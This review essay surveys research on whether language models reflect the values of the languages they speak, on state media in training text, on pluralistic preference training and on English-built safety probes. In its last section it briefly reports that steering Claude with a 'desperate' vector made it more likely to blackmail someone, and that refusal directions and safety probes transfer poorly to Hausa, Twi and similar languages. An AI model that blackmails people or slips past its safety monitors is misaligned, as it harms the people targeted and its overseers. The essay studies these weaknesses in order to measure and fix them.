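If models picked up a culture's values by learning its language, models that are better at Danish should answer more like Danes. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

The researchers asked the models for other people's opinions rather than their own. A typical prompt told the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write their answers. No prompt named a country, so the language was the only clue to whose views to describe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined answer as for or against. If seven of the ten imagined people supported a policy, the model's score for that topic was 0.7. Cultural alignment was the rank correlation between a model's scores and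 the proportions of real people in favour in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

In a regression, better performance on language tests went with better alignment for Gemma in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship varied by language. The last column shows how many of the six models were closer to American values than to those of the language's speakers.

| Language | Change in alignment with language skill, OpenAI | p-value | Models with an American lean |
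|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 | 6 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 | 5 |

In Dutch, OpenAI's better models were less aligned, though GPT-4o improved on its predecessor. The contrast between Dutch and Portuguese is hard to explain by language skill alone. Portuguese may have benefited from a larger body of text by Brazilian writers, but Rystrøm and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest that language skill helps only up to a point. A small Gemma model may fail partly because it can't follow the task well, a problem the OpenAI models probably no longer had.

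These slopes are uncertain because each family contains only three models. The models' answers also varied with wording. When the researchers reworded questions on the same topic, a model's scores agreed with each other much less than the scores of two samples of people from the same country did. Consistency (with a coefficient of 0.62) predicted alignment more strongly than language skill did, as expected, because a model whose answers keep changing can't closely match any population. Even the best alignment scores were only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95.

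The results show that developers can't assume a model that gets better at Dutch will also reflect Dutch values. The models could learn grammar and vocabulary from Dutch text and still answer questions about work or religion as Americans would.

### The cost of drawing languages together

Some methods for improving a model's weaker languages work by making its hidden states for different languages more alike. This helps with facts that are the same everywhere, such as how much of the human body is water, but it may do harm when the right answer depends on where the user lives, as with emergency phone numbers.

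In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B, using Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used academic questions to test whether knowledge carried over between languages, and questions about everyday life in different countries to test local knowledge. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the local questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

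The team compared four methods with the original model. The simplest, further training on example conversations translated from English, raised accuracy on the academic questions by 0.9 percentage points. A second method also rewarded the model for giving a sentence and its translation similar hidden states in a middle layer, and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. A third trained the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, and raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The last, which required no training, added a direction pointing from the other language towards English and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

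All four methods lowered accuracy on the local questions. The third lowered it most, by 3.4 points. The training methods also led models to choose American or British answers more often on local questions that offered them.

The example conversations came from English, so their content may have caused some of this loss. Han and colleagues' steering results suggest that drawing languages together also causes some loss by itself. Adding the English direction to the model trained on translated conversations lowered its local accuracy from 46.90% to 46.45%, without any new text. This drop is small, so the training content may account for more of the loss.

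Their remedy starts by running each local question through the model twice, with and without the country's name:

local direction = average of (hidden state with the country named − hidden state without it)

Adding this direction in a middle layer raised local accuracy from 46.90% to 48.12%, so the model still contained some local knowledge it wasn't using. But accuracy on the academic questions fell slightly. The English direction worked best at layer 20 of 48 and the local direction at layer 28. Surgical steering, which adds each direction at its own layer, improved both kinds of answers compared with adding the English direction alone.

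The steering had the least effect on the models trained most strongly to bring languages together, which still chose American and British answers more often than the original model did. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is permanently lost. The evidence is limited, because knowledge that one kind of steering fails to recover may still be in the model.

The study also tested only local facts, which differ from emotion concepts. Still, the second method rewards a model for representing translations alike, which could move its representation of *frustrado* towards that of "frustrated". Redrawing the map of 200 Spanish emotion words before and after this training would show whether that happens.

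### State media in the training text

The content of the training text in a language matters as well as the amount. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It examines how news controlled by the Chinese government affects models' answers about politics.

An initial search of the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, found about 3.1 million documents (1.64%) with long passages that overlapped with news scripted or selected by the state. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of the material.

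The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B further pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages. Each version also went through ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Training on either of the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so.

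Because the language and number of documents were the same, this comparison separates the effect of content from that of amount much better than a comparison of finished models can. When the model was asked whether China is an autocracy, its answer was still yes after training on 64,000 random web pages, as it had been originally, but changed to China being a democratic country after training on 64,000 scripted articles. English post-training didn't remove what the model had learned from the Chinese text.

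The training also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in Korean. How far the influence spreads therefore seems to depend partly on shared tokens.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, after the answers had been translated into a common language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make answers more uniform across languages.

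This test can't show that state media caused the difference, because Chinese text might favour the government more than English text even without the scripted articles. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence fits all of them best. They also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with a less free press, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language. This is only a correlation, but it extends the pattern well beyond China.

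Chinese models can give American-leaning answers to value surveys and still praise China's government, possibly because the two kinds of answers come from different training text. State-controlled passages were common in documents about leaders and institutions, but no more common than average in documents about football or the weather. State-controlled text wouldn't obviously teach a model how grief relates to regret. Novels, letters or online discussions might, but nobody seems to have repeated the Llama experiment with those kinds of text and then measured emotion or moral concepts.

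The source of training text matters most for languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and reports that these articles make up as much as 17.8% of the available web data in Uyghur. A developer who adds more Uyghur text to make a model less American may therefore also add a lot of state media.

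## What follows for serving users from different cultures

Serving users from different cultures involves several tasks, and a policy that works for one can be wrong for another. Suppose a woman writes to an assistant in Persian that her mother has died, she feels *ænduh*, and her family expects her to give up her job to look after her father. The model has to interpret *ænduh*, which can mean grief or regret, and reply in a way that suits her. If she asks what to do, it also has to weigh her family's wishes against her own.

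A model should interpret *ænduh* the way Persian speakers use it. If it treats the word as English "grief", it may offer a user condolences and overlook that she regrets something, such as not having visited more often. Following local usage does no harm here, because a model can interpret a word as its speakers do without adopting their values.

Information about Persian speakers in general is a poorer guide to the reply than information about this woman, which the model can get by asking her. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, others want a secular one, and both may live on the same street.

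The advice is harder because majority opinion in her country that a daughter should give up her job doesn't establish that a model should tell her to, and Swedish opinion doesn't establish that it should tell her to keep it. Matching local people is therefore right for interpreting the word, unreliable for the condolences and disputable for the advice. Applying one standard everywhere is defensible for the advice but would make the model misread the word.

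Developers have four main ways to decide which values a model acts on. They can apply one standard everywhere, match the average opinion in each country, present a range of views, or let users and communities choose.

### One standard everywhere

Applying the same standard in every country protects people who disagree with the majority around them. National averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable range from 1.12 to 9.02 on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, where 10 means always justifiable. Under a common standard, a model would give a gay teenager the same support in the lowest-scoring country as in the highest-scoring one.

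People who write a standard for a model's values tend to write what seems obvious in their own culture. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants the model to have. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree strongly. The answers correlated most with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came fourteenth, at 0.77, so it isn't quite accurate to call this model's values American.

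On 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered often enough, its answer was outside the range of all 90 national averages. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, which is true of the averages but makes Claude's answers sound more unusual than they are. Claude rated homosexuality 10, and a country can average 10 only if everybody in it answers 10. One country averages 9.02, which is only possible if some people there also answered 10. Claude also had no objection to drug addicts as neighbours, and neither did 64% of people in the most tolerant country. Claude's answers resemble those of one unusually consistent liberal, which is still a narrow standard to apply to the whole world.

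Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Adding a sentence that named the user's country hardly changed the values in Claude's advice (the average effect across 12 countries was about 0.11 standard deviations). The advice changed position in 138 of 545 comparisons, 83 times towards the named country's survey answers. Naming a country isn't a request for local values, though, so this result shows only what Claude does by default.

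A model can hold the same values everywhere and still give different advice in different countries. If a father lives where homosexuality is a crime, the model should tell him about risks to his gay son that a Swedish father wouldn't face, and it can do so without changing its view of the son. Pourdavood coded the values and rhetorical style of each reply but not its practical content, so the study can't show whether Claude adapted its advice in this way.

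It also can't show that the constitution caused the pattern, because there was no version of Claude without one to compare, and models with other kinds of training lean in a similar direction. Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles that Pourdavood examined with a longer document that explains its reasons. In the announcement, Anthropic said it wants Claude to use judgement where people disagree about morality, within a few absolute limits, and that it had sought feedback from experts in fields such as law, theology and psychology. The announcement has no specific guidance on users from different cultures.

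A common standard also has to hold in every language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined how small open models represent harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. As Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations, they found directions by subtracting average hidden states, here those for safe requests from those for harmful ones. They then computed how much of the English direction (*e*), which is associated with refusing, was present in each African language's direction (*d*):

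share retained = (*d*·*e*) / (*e*·*e*)

If *e* is (10, 0) and *d* is (1, 6), the share is 10/100, or 10%. For literal translations of the harmful requests, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six, but it reached 27% for Swahili in Llama. So a rule that developers trained mostly in English may protect Hausa speakers less. How much less is unclear, because the researchers measured hidden states, not how often the models refused.

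### Matching each country's average

A company in California has no obvious right to decide what Koreans or Egyptians owe their parents. A developer could follow surveys of what people in each country think instead of its own opinions, and outsiders could check whether it had.

People in one country disagree too much for an average to serve them well. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between replies to everyday requests. The replies differed in whether they were more traditional or more secular, and in whether they stressed personal freedom or security. The typical person was near the middle on both scales, but each country had many people who favored each of the four combinations. Wu and Piper's readers differed nearly as much within a language as between languages. If half of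 a country rates divorce at 2 and the other half at 8, a model that gives the average answer of 5 agrees with nobody.

Some majorities also accept things that harm people. In one country, the average answer on whether parents can be justified in beating their children is 6.01 out of 10. If a child asked for help because their parents beat them, a model that matched this average would treat the beatings as fairly acceptable. The developer could make exceptions, but it couldn't use the local average to decide which ones, so it would end up with a common standard.

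In practice, a model that tried to match a user's culture would also be relying on its own idea of a country, which can be wrong. Even with cultural prompting, models' answers remain far from those of many populations, and all six models in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study got white Americans' emotional expression backwards. Guessing the country from the language adds more errors. The woman writing in Persian may live in Tehran, Kabul or Los Angeles, and she may have moved there because she disagreed with the people around her in the place she left.

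### Presenting the range of views

A model can describe what different people think and leave the decision to the user. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, one of three forms of pluralism that *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) lists. The woman could read how people in several traditions weigh a daughter's duty, including people in her own country who would tell her to keep working.

This is close to the default in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Asked whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, the assistant should generally present laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance. Another example concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value it and why critics object to some of its rulings on human-rights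 grounds, but doesn't recommend replacing it with modern courts.

However, deciding which views deserve a place is itself a moral judgement. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so the assistant should state plainly that slavery is wrong. But people disagree about whether pressure on a daughter to give up her job violates her rights or is an ordinary family matter. OpenAI also wants the attention each view gets to reflect its acceptance and the evidence for it, but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. A view's acceptance could differ between the world's population, the user's country and the English-language web. For the December 2025 and August 2026 updates to the document, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and other matters, but none that mention culture.

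Giving different views equal weight is also hard. In Pourdavood's study, 61% of Claude's replies presented several views but leaned towards one, and only 5% gave them equal weight. A model could include views from every continent but explain all of them in terms of harm, which would misrepresent the Beijing students who see immoral conduct mainly as uncivilised conduct. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluations should record the distribution of values in a model's answers instead of a single verdict. Such a test could detect that a model favours one view, but probably not that it has misdescribed a concept.

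For condolences, the policy is simply unsuitable. Somebody whose mother has just died doesn't want a survey of mourning customs.

### Letting users or communities choose

The woman could tell the model that she is religious, or that she wants practical advice and no comforting, so that it wouldn't have to guess from her language. Letting users describe themselves handles disagreement within a country better than any other policy, because it also works for people who differ from their neighbours.

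But the user isn't always the one who chooses. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can give them a viewpoint. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a company instructs the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A government or a religious school could likewise choose for people who disagree with it, and the woman's family might want to choose for her.

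OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia and the company's rules for adapting ChatGPT to a country. Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts, and ChatGPT must tell users when it omits something for legal reasons. OpenAI also writes there that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values". Facts are a small part of an answer about a daughter's duty, so it is unclear how far that answer could vary between countries. OpenAI encourages other businesses that use its models to follow its principles for ChatGPT, but doesn't require it.

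Developers have also asked the public about the common rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed parts of it where they didn't. An earlier experiment gathered principles for a constitution from about 1,000 people, but Pourdavood points out that all of them were in the United States. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over the world's countries, there would be about five from each. Consultation can make a common standard fairer, but it doesn't give any community its own standard.

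A developer that lets users choose must also adopt one of the other three policies as the default for users who never state a preference.

### How pooled training overrules a smaller group

Giving people a choice of answers is useful only if the model can produce the ones they might choose, and ordinary preference training makes this harder. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers with higher predicted scores.

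Suppose 80% of the raters come from a group that prefers answer X to answer Y 70% of the time, and 20% come from a group that prefers X only 20% of the time. The share of comparisons that X wins is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60

A standard reward model gives each answer a score *s* such that

probability that X wins = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(Y) − *s*(X)))

When the probability of preferring X is 0.60, the reward model scores X about 0.41 higher than the alternative. If it had learned from the smaller group alone, it would score X 1.39 lower. The pooled score would be the same if everyone mildly preferred X. If training goes far enough, the assistant always gives X, which the smaller group rejects in 80% of its comparisons.

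The result also depends on who does the rating. If the two groups were the same size among users, only 45% of users' preferences would favour X, but the assistant would still give X.

A developer can instead train the reward model to take the group into account, so that the assistant gives X to the larger group and Y to the smaller one. The table shows how often people then get the answer they prefer, both when the assistant knows the user's group and when it has to guess:

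| Method | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: X for all | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| By group, always known | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| By group, 90% of guesses right | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| By group, 70% of guesses right | 58% | 62% | 59% |

Conditioning on a user's group helps the smaller group a great deal and doesn't hurt the larger one, provided the assistant knows which group the user belongs to. If it has to guess, its mistakes leave the larger group worse off than pooling would. When fewer than about 73% of guesses are right, conditioning satisfies fewer preferences overall than pooling does. But at 73%, the smaller group still has 64% of its preferences satisfied, compared with 20% under pooling, so the choice is partly about fairness.

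Conditioning on a user's group also stereotypes people. One in five preferences within the smaller group is for X, and the model's responses no longer satisfy them. If these preferences come from particular people who always prefer X, asking each user would solve the problem. If every member prefers X for one request in five, the model would need more information about the request. The developer also has to find out which group each user belongs to, and users may not want to disclose their religion or ethnicity.

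*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection to training a separate reward model for each group. Separate models rely on stable, coherent groups, but real preferences are fluid and it is sometimes unclear who belongs to which group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls for checking that models conditioned on groups don't amplify stereotypes. It also describes a more basic limit, that no training method can recover options the raters were never offered.

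### Preference data from more countries

Raters usually choose between answers that language models wrote, so the range of those answers limits the preferences they can express. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same everyday requests that they had shown to people. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, a position that matched only 41% of the human preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security. The results show that people who want something more traditional seldom see it, though the 41% isn't a satisfaction rate, because people picked from four ready-made replies while the models wrote freely.

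Raters would also seldom see traditional replies or ones that stress security. When a model wrote four replies to a request independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one stressed security 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked for all four replies at once and told the model to represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The models could therefore express these values but usually didn't by default.

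To test whether this variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues started with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which contains feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in many countries, largely on controversial topics. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the rater, so researchers can separate groups instead of pooling them. Zhang and colleagues kept the requests but varied the candidate replies. They then had GPT-4o choose the reply that best fitted a given value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on those choices.

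When the replies were written independently, the trained models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, even with replies from 21 different models. When a single model produced deliberately varied replies, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. This is the clearest measured effect of any remedy here. However, GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies make a preference learnable. It did not test whether people with traditional values liked the new models better. The result is also limited because PRISM is 99% English.

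The team used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a larger dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so the dataset shows disagreement, whereas most datasets record a single opinion. Participants also wrote their own follow-up messages, which makes the data more natural than translated English conversations. However, a model wrote the candidate replies, and the dataset has no raters from Africa, East Asia or the Arab world.

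The training experiment didn't use this dataset, so it can't show what the native-language data add. Researchers could isolate that effect by training one model on Indian raters' Hindi comparisons and another on the same number of English comparisons from the same raters. Other Hindi speakers could then judge both models' Hindi replies.

Many populations have no preference data at all. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes inferring their values from what a model learned in pretraining. The method gives a model a persona and looks for the set of answers that fit together best, without using examples from real members of the group. The hypothesis is that pretraining gives models distinct value profiles for different populations, which post-training may then collapse. If that is right, the method could be an inexpensive way to reach neglected groups. But outsiders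 write much of the text about small populations, and a coherent set of answers can still be a stereotype.

### Monitoring with probes built from English

Developers can also use hidden states to monitor a model while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail someone, so a company might want a warning when that vector becomes active. Because the vector came from English stories, the warning might not work as well in a Korean conversation.

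Safety probes trained in English can fail in other languages. Oppong and colleagues trained linear probes that accurately separated harmful from safe requests in English, but the same probes often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. They did better on Amharic in some models and did well on Swahili in Llama.

The choice of layer may matter too. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the features that models use for safety in several languages. The languages shared almost none of these features in the early layers and more in the middle layers, but the safety signal was strongest in the late layers. A probe placed at the layer where it works best in English may therefore transfer poorly to other languages.

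Probes for broad emotions seem to transfer better. *Emotions Where Art Thou* tested linear probes within its common emotional subspace. Accuracy in the base version of Llama was 47% for English and 40% for the other languages, but in Ministral it was 39% for English and 45% for the others. Across the five models, accuracy was not consistently lower outside English, and small differences mean little because the datasets vary so much.

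Finer distinctions may transfer less well. A probe for English "frustrated" might classify a Spanish speaker as angry when they are *frustrado* and mostly discouraged. A moral probe built from English sentences about harm might miss conduct that Beijing students would call immoral, such as spitting in the street. Both examples are inferred from how the concepts differ between populations, and neither failure has been measured. Native speakers could test for them by labelling conversations with their own language's emotion and moral words. Developers could then count each probe's false alarms and misses separately for every language, and set its threshold accordingly.
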